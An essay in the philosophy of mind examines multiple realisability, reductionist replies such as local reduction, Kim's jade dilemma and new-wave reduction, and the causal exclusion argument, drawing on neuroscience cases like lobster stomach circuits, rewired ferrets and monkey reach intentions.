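Multiple realisability is a many-to-one relation, in which many physical kinds correspond to one psychological kind. Cross-classification is many-to-many, because it also requires one physical kind to correspond to several psychological kinds. Philosophers do not always separate the two. Fodor suggests that the kinds of the special sciences cross-classify physical kinds, but in the case he describes, different neural structures serve the same psychological function. *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (Bechtel and Mundale, 1997) applies the term "multiple realizability" to both directions.

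The distinction affects what a physiologist could infer. Suppose that two kinds of neural state, N₁ and N₂, both realise hunger and never realise anything else. A physiologist who knows that an animal is in N₁ can infer that it is hungry, but can't infer from its hunger which of the two states it is in, so the bridge law fails only in the direction from hunger to neural state. If N₁ realised hunger in some animals and thirst in others, the inference from N₁ to hunger would fail too.

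Different physical things can play the same role, as beads and banknotes do when both are used as payment. The same physical event can also play different roles, since a pen movement that makes a payment on a cheque does not make one in a visitors' book. Putnam's comparison of species supports only the first claim. The evidence for the second consists of cases like Twin Earth and a circuit that can be read in two ways, which depend on what lies outside the system and not on variety within it.

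### When a difference counts

No two brains are exactly alike, so if every physical difference counted, multiple realisation would be everywhere and would prove very little. In 2000 the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro proposed a stricter test, under which two objects are different realisations of a kind only if they differ in the properties that enable them to do what things of that kind do.

Shapiro illustrated this with corkscrews. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not different realisations, because the colour makes no difference to how they remove corks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says the same of a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one, since both metals are suitable for the job. But a waiter's corkscrew and a double-lever corkscrew are different realisations. The waiter's corkscrew has one hinged lever that rests on the rim of the bottle, whereas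 the double-lever corkscrew has two arms that rise as the screw goes in and lift the cork when pushed down.

One could object that both corkscrews work in the same way, since each drives a screw into the cork and levers it out. Shapiro's test excludes differences that do not matter to the function, but it does not specify how much detail to include when we describe how an object performs that function.

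Shapiro also used the test to pose a dilemma. If two realisers share most of the properties that matter to their function, they are not really different realisations. If they share few or none, few laws will hold for both, and these will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice. Either way, there is no single kind with both different realisations and interesting laws of its own, which is what Fodor wanted.

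In *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, Rosenberg (2001) replied that evolution makes causally different realisers very likely. Natural selection favours structures for their effects, so it does not favour either of two structures that have the same effect. Competition between organisms also keeps changing the problems they have to solve, which encourages new solutions. Rosenberg's example is heredity. Biologists could say that all genes consist of DNA until they discovered viruses whose genes consist of RNA. DNA and RNA are chemically similar, but prions, the proteins that cause mad cow disease, pass on their shape without any nucleic acid. Rosenberg expects the realisations of thought to be even more varied, because thinking is much more complicated than copying a molecule.

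Rosenberg's argument makes variety likely over long periods, but it shows little about how much variety there is now among the brains of one species. Selection also works on what organisms inherit, and it can preserve a mechanism for hundreds of millions of years. Rosenberg accepts that the best evidence must eventually come from detailed studies of the brain. He also doesn't resolve the second half of Shapiro's dilemma, which is that the more the realisers differ, the harder it is to see why they should obey the same interesting laws.

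Pylyshyn's examples, though, share a generalisation that is not dull: people who believe there has been an accident will phone for help. This is more informative than the generalisation that mousetraps catch mice. Nobody has shown that the neural states behind this belief differ in ways that affect how people reach the decision to phone, but if they do, the generalisation is a counterexample to Shapiro's dilemma.

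### Coarse descriptions of minds and fine descriptions of brains

Bechtel and Mundale argue that multiple realisation looks common because philosophers describe brains in more detail than minds. Philosophers count a hungry octopus and a hungry person as being in the same psychological state because both are looking for food, but count their brain states as different because the brains differ in structure. If they described the mental states as precisely as the brain states, they would no longer call the hunger the same, since octopuses and people look for different foods in different ways. They might also find that the brain states were the same if they described them as loosely as the mental states. Bechtel and Mundale add that it makes little sense to ask whether two mental states are the same without saying what the comparison is for. They repeat both points in a longer article, *Multiple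 realizability revisited* (1999).

They also argue that neuroscientists would work quite differently if brains varied as much as philosophers suppose. In 1909, Korbinian Brodmann published a map of the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, based on its types and layers of cells. He compared 55 species of mammal and used the same numbers for areas that he took to correspond. Neuroscientists still use his map, and they have learned much of what they know about human vision from experiments on macaque monkeys. In brain-imaging studies, researchers often fit the brains of several people to a common set of coordinates and average the results. If the same task engaged unrelated areas in each person, little would remain after averaging.

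However, these comparisons, including Brodmann's, are mostly between related mammals. Sungsu Kim replied in *Testing Multiple Realizability* that traits inherited from a common ancestor are the wrong evidence, because we would expect them to have a similar basis whether or not other bases were possible. The relevant traits are those that evolved independently, as in Putnam's octopus, since they show whether different bases for a psychological capacity have evolved.

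It is also less clear what a coarse description would be for brains than for minds. *What is "the grain problem"?*, a post on the Brains blog, notes that visual capacities can be ordered from general to specific (vision, colour vision, normal human colour vision), but asks what the corresponding series would be for their biological realisers. A useful coarse neural category must not only leave out detail but also pick out something that the hungry octopus and the hungry person share, and the two sides disagree about whether such a thing exists.

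Whether memory is multiply realised can depend on the level one examines. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts human memory, which depends on the hippocampus, with that of bees, which depends on mushroom bodies, a quite different kind of structure. But the philosopher John Bickle points to experiments on fruit flies, sea slugs and mice in which the same chain of molecules inside neurons helps turn short-term memories into long-term ones. By altering one protein in the chain, experimenters have bred animals that can still form short-term memories but cannot make them last. The philosopher Ken Aizawa replies that these proteins and their genes vary between species. Even if Bickle is right, the shared chemistry explains how animals store memories, not what the memories are about, since a fly remembering an odour and a mouse remembering a place use the same molecules.

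Bechtel and Mundale's evidence has a similar limit, because it concerns which parts of the brain perform which functions. Two people may use the same area to recognise faces but represent a particular face with different patterns of activity. Rosenberg makes the general point that a reduction would have to link particular thoughts to their neural realisations, which is much harder than locating a mental capacity in the brain.

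### How common the clear cases are

Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), collected these worries into four conditions. They state them for any two sciences, but the conditions are easier to follow for psychology and neuroscience. Two brain states are different realisations of one psychological kind if:

- psychology puts them in the same kind;
- neuroscience puts them in different kinds;
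- the features by which neuroscience distinguishes them are among the features that make them the same psychological kind;
- the differences between them are more than the individual differences one already finds among members of that psychological kind.

Corkscrews of different colours fail the third condition. Two waiter's corkscrews whose handles differ slightly in length meet the third condition, because length affects leverage, but they fail the fourth, because small differences in length are ordinary variation within one type.

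Polger and Shapiro accept that multiple realisation occurs, but conclude that it is relatively uncommon in nature and that many of the standard examples fail their conditions. Aizawa and Carl Gillett had put forward a case from human vision, in which the light-sensitive proteins in the cones differ slightly between people with normal colour vision. Polger and Shapiro reply that the proteins differ only as much as one would expect between such people, so the case fails the fourth condition.

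The conditions are not always easy to apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Polger and Shapiro argued in 2012 that camera eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects were not a real case of multiple realisation. The two eyes do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely, but do different things when described finely, because they respond to different ranges of light. In their 2016 book, the two kinds of eye satisfy all four conditions. The eyes were the same in both analyses, so the verdict must have depended on how one describes what eyes do.

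The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that the fourth condition probably excludes many cases in which a living system keeps working despite changes to its parts. Biologists call this robustness and regard it as an important fact about organisms, so a definition that leaves it out may be too narrow. Umut Baysan objects that Polger and Shapiro focus on actual cases, whereas Putnam and Fodor also relied on possible ones. A bridge law has to cover possible creatures, so a shortage of actual examples does not prove that bridge laws exist. Polger and Shapiro answer that claims about what is possible also need evidence, and that the best evidence would be many actual cases.

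They are right that nobody should assume multiple realisation without evidence. But Ronald Endicott points out that they offer few, if any, examples of a psychological kind that is identical to a neural kind. Neither side has many well-established cases to support its view. The most useful evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know exactly how the realisers differ.

### A lobster's stomach and a ferret's cortex

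Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated a circuit that controls rhythmic stomach movements in lobsters and crabs. Their model had three neurons that fire in bursts, one after another. They combined five or six versions of each neuron with five or six strengths for each of the seven connections, which gave just over 20 million different circuits. They compared the rhythm of each circuit with recordings from lobsters. About 450,000 circuits, roughly 2 per cent, produced a rhythm within the range found in the animals, and some of these had very different neurons and connections but almost the same rhythm.

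A simulation shows that this variety is possible but leaves open whether lobsters have it. Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006) looked for it in crabs by measuring the same identifiable neuron in different animals. Three of its potassium currents varied between animals by a factor of two to four.

In these circuits, a change in one connection can offset a change in another and leave the rhythm almost unchanged. Aizawa calls this multiple realisation by compensatory differences. He uses it to answer Shapiro's dilemma, because the realisers differ in properties that matter to the function but the function stays the same. Someone who accepts Polger and Shapiro's conditions might reply that the circuits all have the same three types of neuron and differ only in amounts, like corkscrews with handles of different lengths. But a longer handle makes a corkscrew work slightly differently, whereas the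 differences between these circuits can compensate for one another.

The rhythm, however, does not represent anything. The researchers could describe it by the timing of the bursts, which is a neurophysiological property. Their study therefore shows that one neurophysiological kind has many realisations at a lower level of neurophysiology. This gives some support to Pylyshyn, because it shows how much a circuit's details can vary while its output stays the same. It also supports Patricia Churchland's reply to him, because circuits with very different details still share a neural property, which a physiologist can find by looking at the whole circuit.

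The experiments on ferrets bear more directly on representation. Early in the animals' development, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur (2000) redirected nerve fibres from the eye so that, on one side of the brain only, they fed into the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. They trained the ferrets to go to one place for a reward when they saw a light and to another when they heard a sound, showing the light only to the normal side. When the researchers later showed the light to the rewired side, the ferrets went to the place for light. The auditory cortex on that side was passing on information from the eye, and the animals treated the light as something seen rather than heard.

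The rewired ferrets are a less clear case of one psychological function, seeing, in two different kinds of cortex than they first appear. They saw less well than normal ferrets, and their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomical features of visual cortex. Shapiro argued that the differences between the brains explain only the differences in how well the animals saw. To the extent that the rewired ferrets could see normally, they may have done so because their auditory cortex had become more like visual cortex. Recovery from brain damage raises the same problem, since people who regain speech or movement using other parts of the brain usually perform worse than before.

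The ferrets also bear on the other direction of cross-classification. The same area of cortex represents sounds in a normal ferret and lights in a rewired one, so its location does not determine what its activity represents. In a milder example, after damage to a nerve from a monkey's hand, the part of the cortex that used to respond to one area of the hand may come to respond to another. But the physical state changes in both cases. The rewired ferret's auditory cortex had changed internally as well as receiving different input, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the cortex's connections from that of its internal structure.

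For human thought, the closest evidence comes from brain imaging. The philosopher Carrie Figdor (2010) draws on what biologists call degeneracy, the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. She notes that imaging studies often find activity in different areas when different people perform the same task, and sometimes when one person repeats it. She separates the cases that amount to multiple realisation from those that do not, and concludes that multiple realisation is a serious empirical hypothesis. Averaging across people, which Bechtel and Mundale cite as evidence of what brains have in common, would hide this variation. But two people can also do the same task by different methods, for example by picturing a list of words or repeating it silently. Activity in different areas would then reflect different psychological processes, so researchers have to show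 that both people were thinking in the same way before counting it as multiple realisation.

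## Reductionist replies that accept multiple realisability

Suppose Putnam turns out to be right, and both pain and the belief that there has been an accident have many neural forms. Fodor argued that no bridge law would then link either of them to a neural kind, so psychology would not reduce to neurophysiology. Many reductionists accept multiple realisability but reject Fodor's conclusion.

### Reducing pain one species at a time

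The philosopher David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969, in a review of the book that contained Putnam's paper. He wrote that anyone who identifies pain with a brain state should expect it to be a different state in people than in molluscs, just as the winning number in a lottery changes from week to week. On this view, reductionists need separate accounts of human pain and octopus pain, but not an account of pain in general.

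Paul and Patricia Churchland supported local reduction with an example from physics. Thermodynamics, the science of heat, is the textbook case of a theory that reduces to another, statistical mechanics, which describes large numbers of particles. The temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules. In a solid, the atoms vibrate about fixed positions, and in a plasma they have broken up into electrons and charged ions, so temperature has a different basis in each. Even empty space has a temperature if it contains radiation. They argued that if this variety does not prevent thermodynamics from being reduced, similar variety should not prevent psychology from being reduced.

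Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, put the idea more exactly. Anything with a mental property M belongs to some type of physical structure T and has some physical property P, and it is a law that things of type T have M exactly when they have P. This two-way bridge law holds only within T. Kim argues for it by imagining an engineer who builds a device with a psychology. To control when the device is in pain, the engineer has to know which of its physical states is enough for pain, and that it will not be in pain without that state.

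Kim allows T to be narrower than a species, since the basis of pain might change even within one organism over time. In *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, the philosopher Ned Block (1996) narrows the type from human pain to "Ned-pain" and then "Ned-pain-now". A law about a narrower type covers fewer new cases. A law about Ned-pain-now amounts to little more than the claim that one particular pain is a particular physical event, which is token physicalism, a view Fodor never denied.

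The usual objection to local reduction is that it leaves out whatever holds across species. If injured rats, octopuses and people all learn to avoid what hurt them, three separate reductions would explain each case, but not why one generalisation covers them all. Elliott Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, thinks there are several questions about reduction here. If psychologists explain behaviour by pain in general, and not only by human pain, reductionism may be right about human pain but wrong about psychology as a whole.

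Temperature helps local reductionists less than it seems to. Thermodynamics has laws that apply across the different cases: a hot iron bar gives up energy to cooler air until the two have the same temperature. Separate definitions of temperature for metals and for gases would not explain why. Statistical mechanics explains it with a single definition:

1/T = ∂S/∂E

Here E is the energy of a body and S is its entropy, a logarithmic measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with its overall state. When the bar loses a little energy, its entropy falls, and the air's entropy rises by more. Energy keeps flowing until the gain equals the loss, which happens when ∂S/∂E is the same for both. The definition does not mention molecules, so it applies equally to gases, solids, plasmas and radiation.

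Physicists therefore reduced temperature in general, by finding an abstract property that all the cases share. This is closer to Patricia Churchland's other suggestion, that neuroscientists might find a common property at a level above single cells, than to local reduction. Nobody has yet found such a property for pain or belief.

### The jade dilemma

Jade is either of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures. Kim imagines people examining millions of pieces of jade, finding them all green, and then discovering that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but none that nephrite is. Philosophers call a category projectible if finding a property in some of its members gives us reason to expect it in the next one. Kim concludes that jade is not projectible, and therefore that "jade is green" is two laws joined together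 rather than a law itself.

Block uses a medical example to illustrate the general problem. Suppose doctors have records of 50,000 people with arthritis whom ibuprofen has helped. Each also belongs to the category "people with arthritis or lupus". If that category were projectible, the records would be evidence that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, even though they include no cases of lupus.

Kim's argument against an independent science of psychology, as Block reconstructs it, has five premises:

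1. The kinds of a science must be projectible.
2. By the laws of nature, a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of the physical states that realise pain, such as Nₕ in humans, Nᵣ in reptiles or Nₘ in Martians.
3. If the laws of nature guarantee that two categories cover the same cases, then either both are projectible or neither is.
4. If both are, "Nₕ or Nᵣ or Nₘ" is a physical kind, and pain reduces to it.
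5. If neither is, pain is not a kind, and there are no laws about pain in general. Human pain may still be a kind, but it reduces to Nₕ.

Kim thinks neither is projectible. Suppose psychologists have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. If this is true because of how human brains are wired, we have no reason to expect it of Martians, whose brains are wired differently. Psychology would then break up into separate theories for separate types of structure. In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock rejects this conclusion but agrees it would undermine an assumption most philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists make.

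Functionalists may reply that pain is more abstract than any such list, because being in pain is being in some state that plays a certain causal role. Kim answers that if Nₕ, Nᵣ and Nₘ are the only states that play this role, then being in some state that plays it is the same as being in Nₕ, Nᵣ or Nₘ.

According to Block, one of Fodor's points in his 1997 reply to Kim is that only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, whereas the list of physical states that could realise pain is open-ended, because creatures made of silicon might feel pain even if none exist. Block thinks this makes matters worse for Fodor, since an open-ended list is even less likely to be projectible than a closed one.

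Fodor's other reply denies the third premise. According to Barry Loewer's *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (2009), Fodor holds that evidence bears on a hypothesis as we word it, so "pain" can be projectible even if the equivalent list is not. This is plausible if we don't know that the two are equivalent, but Sober points out that once we do, any theory of evidence based on probabilities will treat them alike. Fodor's reply explains how psychologists can make progress without knowing much about the brain, but not why their kinds would survive if they knew everything about it.

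### Whether different realisers behave alike

Block argues that the realisers of a mental kind probably have more in common than either Kim or Fodor assumes, because the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that satisfies a given description. He calls this the Disney Principle, after Walt Disney's films, in which teacups think and talk, whereas anything that can think in the real world needs more structure than a teacup. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design must work within those limits, and they also push different mechanisms towards similar results.

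He therefore expects only some psychological properties to carry over from one realiser to another. After losing a hand, some people feel the missing hand being touched when something touches their cheek, because the areas of cortex for the hand and the cheek are next to each other. There is little reason to expect this in a creature with a different brain. But the psychologist Roger Shepard studied how people and animals generalise from one stimulus to others, and found a pattern that does seem to carry over. The probability of generalising falls roughly exponentially with distance in an abstract psychological space. The pattern appears in pigeons looking at colours and in people listening to Morse code. Shepard also showed that, given a few simple assumptions about a creature's surroundings and needs, a good engineer would build the same curve into it.

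On this view, being a kind is relative and comes in degrees. Perception, for example, is a good category for predicting how creatures generalise but a poor one for predicting where they will feel a missing hand. This greatly weakens Kim's dilemma, whose fourth and fifth premises treat being a kind as all or nothing, and Fodor's argument, which relies on the same notion. Block concludes that if reduction depends on an absolute notion of a kind, there is no fact about whether psychology reduces. He still thinks Fodor and Putnam were right that some laws of perception cover physically quite varied systems.

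It is unclear how much of psychology this rescues, and Block admits that nobody knows how tight the natural limits are. He also warns against easy evolutionary stories, such as the idea that pain should distract us so that we attend to the injury. Someone with a sprained ankle who is running away from a bear would do better not to be distracted. Even Shepard's data come from animals with a common ancestor, so the similarity might be inherited. His derivation of the curve therefore gives stronger support than his data do to the claim that unrelated creatures would share it.

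David Papineau and Graham Macdonald had also appealed to selection in this way, and Ruth Millikan raises a more basic objection in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*. Selection can explain why different mechanisms have the same function, but she sees no reason to expect them to be alike in other ways. Penguins, alligators and otters use quite different bones and muscles to swim with motions much like those of fish, but frogs swim with different motions.

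Millikan thinks the generalisations of psychology hold because human beings are what she calls a historical kind. The members of such a kind are alike because they were copied from one another or from the same model, or because the same surroundings shaped them. Her example is the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. These cars have the same strengths and weaknesses, including fenders that tend to rust, because they were all built from one plan with similar machines. She therefore thinks there can be a science of human psychology, though its generalisations will have exceptions. But she denies that one empirical science could cover humans, Martians and robots not modelled on either.

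Shepard's generalisation curve looks like a counterexample, since a single reason seems to explain it in any creature that has to guess which things are alike. Millikan could reply that Shepard's derivation is mathematics about how to guess well, and that we can find out only by observation whether a particular creature does so.

Pylyshyn can accept most of this. His examples concern people who know the American emergency number, and such people share a great deal of history. Millikan also describes variety among humans that suits Pylyshyn's argument. People learn to do the same thing by different methods. For example, they multiply in their heads in different ways depending on which results they remember. The same desire can therefore reliably lead to the same outcome through different mechanisms. She supports this with everyday examples, not measurements of brains. Her argument also does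 not rule out a psychology that covers both people and a neural network that has learned from human writing, because the network's behaviour partly copies theirs.

Loewer argues that psychology is independent of physics only in its concepts and its evidence. A biologist, for instance, can have good evidence for Mendel's laws of heredity without knowing how physics makes them true. To rule out a stronger independence, Loewer imagines two worlds that match in every physical respect, although a certain psychological law holds in only one of them. If physical things make up everything there is, and the laws of physics fix how they behave, people would do the same things in both worlds. They would also have done the same things in any other physically possible circumstances, so the extra law would make no detectable difference. The weaker independence is enough for Pylyshyn, who claims only that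 neurophysiologists lack the vocabulary to state certain generalisations.

### The square peg and the round hole

Putnam gave another argument for higher-level explanation, using the example of a wooden board and a peg. The board has a square hole one inch wide and a round hole one inch across. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one, because each face of the peg is about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. Putnam held that the shapes and sizes explain this, given that the peg and board are rigid. He thought a description of all their atoms would be a terrible explanation, or none at all, since the result would be the same with different atoms.

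Sober replies that an explanation with more detail than we want is still an explanation. The colour of the peg is irrelevant because it has no effect on where the peg will go, but the atoms do have an effect. The geometrical explanation is more general and the atomic one is deeper, and Sober argues that the choice between them is a matter of taste. One person may want to know only that two pegs have the same shape, while another may find it more illuminating to learn how two different materials produce the same result.

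He takes a similar view of laws. Suppose a higher-level property P has two possible realisers, A₁ and A₂, and another property Q has two, B₁ and B₂.

- If A₁ then B₁, and if A₂ then B₂.
- Something has P exactly when it has A₁ or A₂, and has Q exactly when it has B₁ or B₂.
- Therefore, if P then Q.

Fodor would not count this as a reduction, because the middle line contains "or" and so does not state laws. Sober finds the law less mysterious after the derivation, and doubts that "or" makes much difference. The law that water boils above 100 °C also covers a list of cases: 101 °C, 102 °C and so on. He grants that water boils by the same physical process at all these temperatures, whereas A₁ and A₂ may work differently, but he does not see why that difference should disqualify a law.

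His best case for detail is smoking. Suppose that all cigarette smoke contains one of two harmful ingredients, A₁ or A₂, and let P be smoking and Q lung cancer. The probability that a smoker gets cancer is then an average:

Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | A₁) × Pr(A₁ | P) + Pr(Q | A₂) × Pr(A₂ | P)

In an invented example, half of all smokers inhale A₁ and have a 30 per cent risk, while the other half inhale A₂ and have a 10 per cent risk, so the overall risk is 20 per cent. Someone who knows which ingredient a smoker inhaled can predict that smoker's risk better than someone who knows only that they smoke. If most smokers switched to cigarettes with A₂, the overall risk would fall, although neither ingredient had become safer.

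This formula also shows an objective difference between the two examples. Knowing the ingredient improves the prediction, but knowing the arrangement of atoms doesn't, because any arrangement that keeps the peg and the board rigid and the same size gives the same result. We can therefore ask whether the neural states behind the belief that there has been an accident are like the atoms or like the ingredients. If all of them make phoning for help equally likely, a psychologist can ignore their differences and predict the call just as well. If some make it much less likely, the neural details matter even to someone who only wants to predict the call. The answer may differ between beliefs. The peg is an unusually easy case because, as Block notes, the explanation depends mostly on geometry.

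An example from Philip Kitcher, which Loewer discusses, is a harder test for Sober. In the early eighteenth century, John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of the previous 82 years. A physical account of every conception in that period, with the totals added up year by year, would imply this result but still leave it looking like a gigantic coincidence. Ronald Fisher's evolutionary explanation removes that impression. When one sex is scarcer among adults, its members have more children on average, so selection favours parents who tend to produce that sex. If more boys than girls die before adulthood, selection will favour a surplus of boys at birth.

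Loewer replies that if the regularity follows from the laws of physics, a law of biology cannot make it less of a coincidence. Someone who knew all the physics, and which physical states count as which biological ones, could check every possible case and find that the regularity holds. This is right, but they would need biological categories to know which cases to check.

Sober seems to accept something close to this. In a passage from his textbook *The Philosophy of Biology* (2000) that Rosenberg quotes, he says that physics can perhaps explain any single event that biology can, but not what several events have in common. In the 1999 paper he had distinguished describing a pattern from explaining it, and said that reductionists claim physics can explain it. But if someone asks why people who saw a crash, heard a cry or spoke to a passer-by all phoned for help, the answer has to mention what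 they had in common. Our interests determine whether we ask this question or ask why one man's finger moved, but a list of separate neural histories is still not a good answer to both.

### Deriving an image of the old theory

Clifford Hooker, Paul Churchland and John Bickle changed what a reduction has to derive. Bickle called the approach "new wave" in his book *Psychoneural Reduction* (1998). One starts from the newer, more basic theory, adds assumptions about the conditions in which the old theory worked, and derives a set of laws in the newer theory's vocabulary. These laws resemble the old theory and serve as an "image" of it, which one then compares with the old theory. The derivation doesn't need bridge laws because the old laws themselves are never derived.

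The approach suits theories that are useful but not quite true, because a true theory cannot imply a false one. In Newton's mechanics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, mv. In Einstein's relativity it is mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. The two differ by only about 0.005 per cent at one per cent of the speed of light, but at 87 per cent the relativistic momentum is about twice the Newtonian one. So relativity gives us a law very close to Newton's only if we assume low speeds.

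How closely the image resembles the old theory determines what happens to the old theory's categories. If the match is close enough, scientists keep the categories and identify them with new ones, as they identified light with electromagnetic waves. If the match is too poor, they replace the categories. Chemists once thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, but they gave up phlogiston when they explained burning by oxygen instead. Churchland expected scientists to abandon the categories of belief and desire too. Bickle expected neuroscientists to revise these categories heavily but not discard them altogether.

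One objection is that this changes what reductionists had to show. Fodor denied that the laws of psychology follow from those of neurophysiology through laws linking psychological kinds to neurophysiological kinds. He could accept that an image resembling psychology exists, so the image does not prove him wrong. New-wave reductionists can answer that Fodor's standard was too strict, and that even some of the best reductions in physics would fail it. That is a fair answer to Fodor, but Pylyshyn's argument does not depend on Fodor's standard.

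If a belief has many neural forms, neuroscientists may have to derive a separate image for each, which brings back the problem of local reduction. They also have to recognise these different neural laws as images of the same psychological law. As with Smolensky's circuit network and Ohm's law, they can do this only if they already know what the states stand for. Block makes a related point. One could add translations of psychological laws to physics and deduce the original laws from them, but the deduction does not explain much if we have to do psychology to find out what to add.

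## Whether neural causes and mechanisms make representational explanation redundant

Even if psychologists need the word "belief" to state what several people had in common, beliefs may not cause anything. When the man who saw the crash dials 911, nerve cells move his finger. If those cells are enough to produce the movement, it is hard to see what his belief that there has been an accident could add. Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into the exclusion argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls it the leading objection to the view that actions have both a sufficient physical cause and a distinct mental one.

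### The exclusion argument

List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, set out a version of the argument that is directed against free will. Applied to the phone call, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If the man's movement has a cause at a certain time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
2. His belief is not identical to any physical state, but the state of his brain guarantees that he has it.
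3. If an event has a sufficient physical cause, nothing else that happens at the same time also causes it, except in cases of overdetermination.
4. The belief and the brain state are not a case of overdetermination.
5. So the belief does not cause the movement.

An effect is overdetermined when it has two independent causes, each sufficient to produce it, as when two assassins fatally shoot the same victim at the same moment. A belief, by contrast, depends on the brain state that realises it. It would also be very strange if every human action had two independent causes.

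Fodor and other token physicalists can say that the man's belief is an event in his brain, so the two are a single cause and don't compete. But we can still ask which properties of that event give it its effects. In an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a soprano sings a word and shatters a glass. Her singing has both a pitch and a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever the word meant. Perhaps what a belief is about is equally irrelevant to the movements it causes.

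Denying the first premise does not help much, because List and Menzies show that the argument works without it if every cause is sufficient for its effect. Suppose the belief is sufficient for the call. The brain state is sufficient for the belief, so it is also sufficient for the call. By the third premise, it therefore excludes the belief as a cause of the call.

Kim thought physicalists should give up the second premise and identify a person's beliefs with their physical realisers, rather than conclude that beliefs do nothing. This is the kind of local reduction he also defended with his example of jade. The exclusion argument is therefore an argument for reduction. Anyone who agrees with Pylyshyn that beliefs are not neural kinds, but also thinks people phone for help because of what they believe, has to reject some other premise.

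### The pigeon and the scarlet triangle

Critics of the argument usually dispute its third premise. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy*, discuss an example that Stephen Yablo published in 1992. A pigeon trained to peck only at red things sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, since anything scarlet is red. But if the triangle had not been scarlet, it might have been crimson, and the pigeon would still have pecked. If the triangle had not been red, the pigeon would not have pecked. Yablo concluded that the triangle's being red was the cause, because a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning it should include what the effect requires and leave out what makes no difference.

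List and Menzies turn this into a definition. A makes a difference to B if both of these are true:

- If A were to occur, B would occur.
- If A were not to occur, B would not occur.

Being scarlet was sufficient for the peck but does not meet the second condition, while being red meets both. So one property can be sufficient for an event while a different property makes the difference to it, and the third premise is false. The same may be true of the man at the telephone. He would still have phoned if his neurons had fired in a slightly different pattern that also amounted to believing there had been an accident, but he would not have phoned without that belief.

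Whether this is so depends on the case. If the trainer had rewarded the pigeon only for pecking at scarlet, painting the triangle red would not have been enough to make it peck, because the painter might have chosen crimson. List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, treat exclusion as contingent. They argue that in some cases the higher-level property excludes the lower-level one, which is too specific to count as a cause.

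The philosopher James Woodward defines causation more permissively: roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention changes X without affecting Y by any other route. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri point out that scarlet passes this test, since the pigeon would not peck if someone repainted the triangle green. On Woodward's definition, both red and scarlet are causes. An event can therefore have two connected causes, so the third premise fails, and nobody has to deny that neurons move fingers. On the stricter definition, the particular firing pattern may not count as a cause of the movement at all, which makes the first premise doubtful too if "cause" means the same throughout the argument.

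Marras and Yli-Vakkuri prefer Woodward's definition and suggest that proportionality is a condition on good causal explanations, not on causes. This seems right, since "The triangle was scarlet" is a true but misleading answer to someone who wants to know when the pigeon will peck. In a later chapter, *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, Woodward also distances himself from Menzies over the role of proportionality in defining causation.

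Michael Baumgartner raised a difficulty for Woodward's reply. Nobody can change the man's belief without changing his brain, and his brain affects his finger, so any change to his belief seems to affect his finger by a second route. Woodward answers that we should hold other factors fixed only if they can vary independently of the one we are testing. A doctor can test whether hot rooms make people drowsy by turning up the heating, even though this also speeds up the air molecules. Scientists do treat such cases this way. Kim could say that Woodward's answer assumes what he disputes, that the belief and its realiser are not competing causes, but he would then have to explain why the same objection does not apply to temperature.

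### Intended reaches in a monkey's cortex

Woodward (2008), in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*, applied his account to research on the posterior parietal cortex, a brain region that helps to plan movements. Researchers can tell from the firing of neurons there where a monkey is about to reach. For example, Quian Quiroga, Snyder and colleagues (2006), in *Movement Intention Is Better Predicted than Attention in the Posterior Parietal Cortex*, predicted two monkeys' planned movements on individual trials significantly better than they predicted the locations of the targets. Neurons in one part of the region were better for predicting reaches, and those in another part for predicting eye movements.

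Many firing patterns can encode the same intention. Let N₁₁, N₁₂ and N₁₃ be patterns that encode a monkey's intention to reach left, and N₂₁, N₂₂ and N₂₃ patterns that encode its intention to reach right. On one trial, N₁₁ occurs and the monkey reaches left. N₁₁ is a cause of the reach in Woodward's sense, because the monkey would have reached right if N₁₁ had been replaced with N₂₁. But if N₁₁ had been replaced with N₁₂, the monkey would still have reached left. To know which changes would have altered the reach, someone needs to know more than that N₁₁ caused it. It is enough to know that the monkey intended to reach left, because changes in the intention correspond to changes in where the arm goes.

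This is a good answer to the claim that intentions are redundant, but it is compatible with much of the reductionist's position. The programs that predict reaches use firing rates. If such a program predicts "left" whenever a weighted sum of many neurons' rates passes a threshold, then N₁₁, N₁₂ and N₁₃ share a neural property, which is having a sum above that threshold. The variable that corresponds to the reach might be both an intention and a property of a population of neurons, as Patricia Churchland's reply to Pylyshyn would suggest. Woodward's argument shows that the cause is coarser than a single firing pattern, but it doesn't show that the cause isn't neural.

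Still, the monkey experiments give the reductionist only limited support. The experimenters chose the possible targets, so they knew which intentions to look for and could sort the firing patterns accordingly. An intention to reach left is also closely tied to one kind of movement. Nobody has a program that can use neural activity to identify everyone who believes there has been an accident, whether they saw the crash or heard about it in Spanish.

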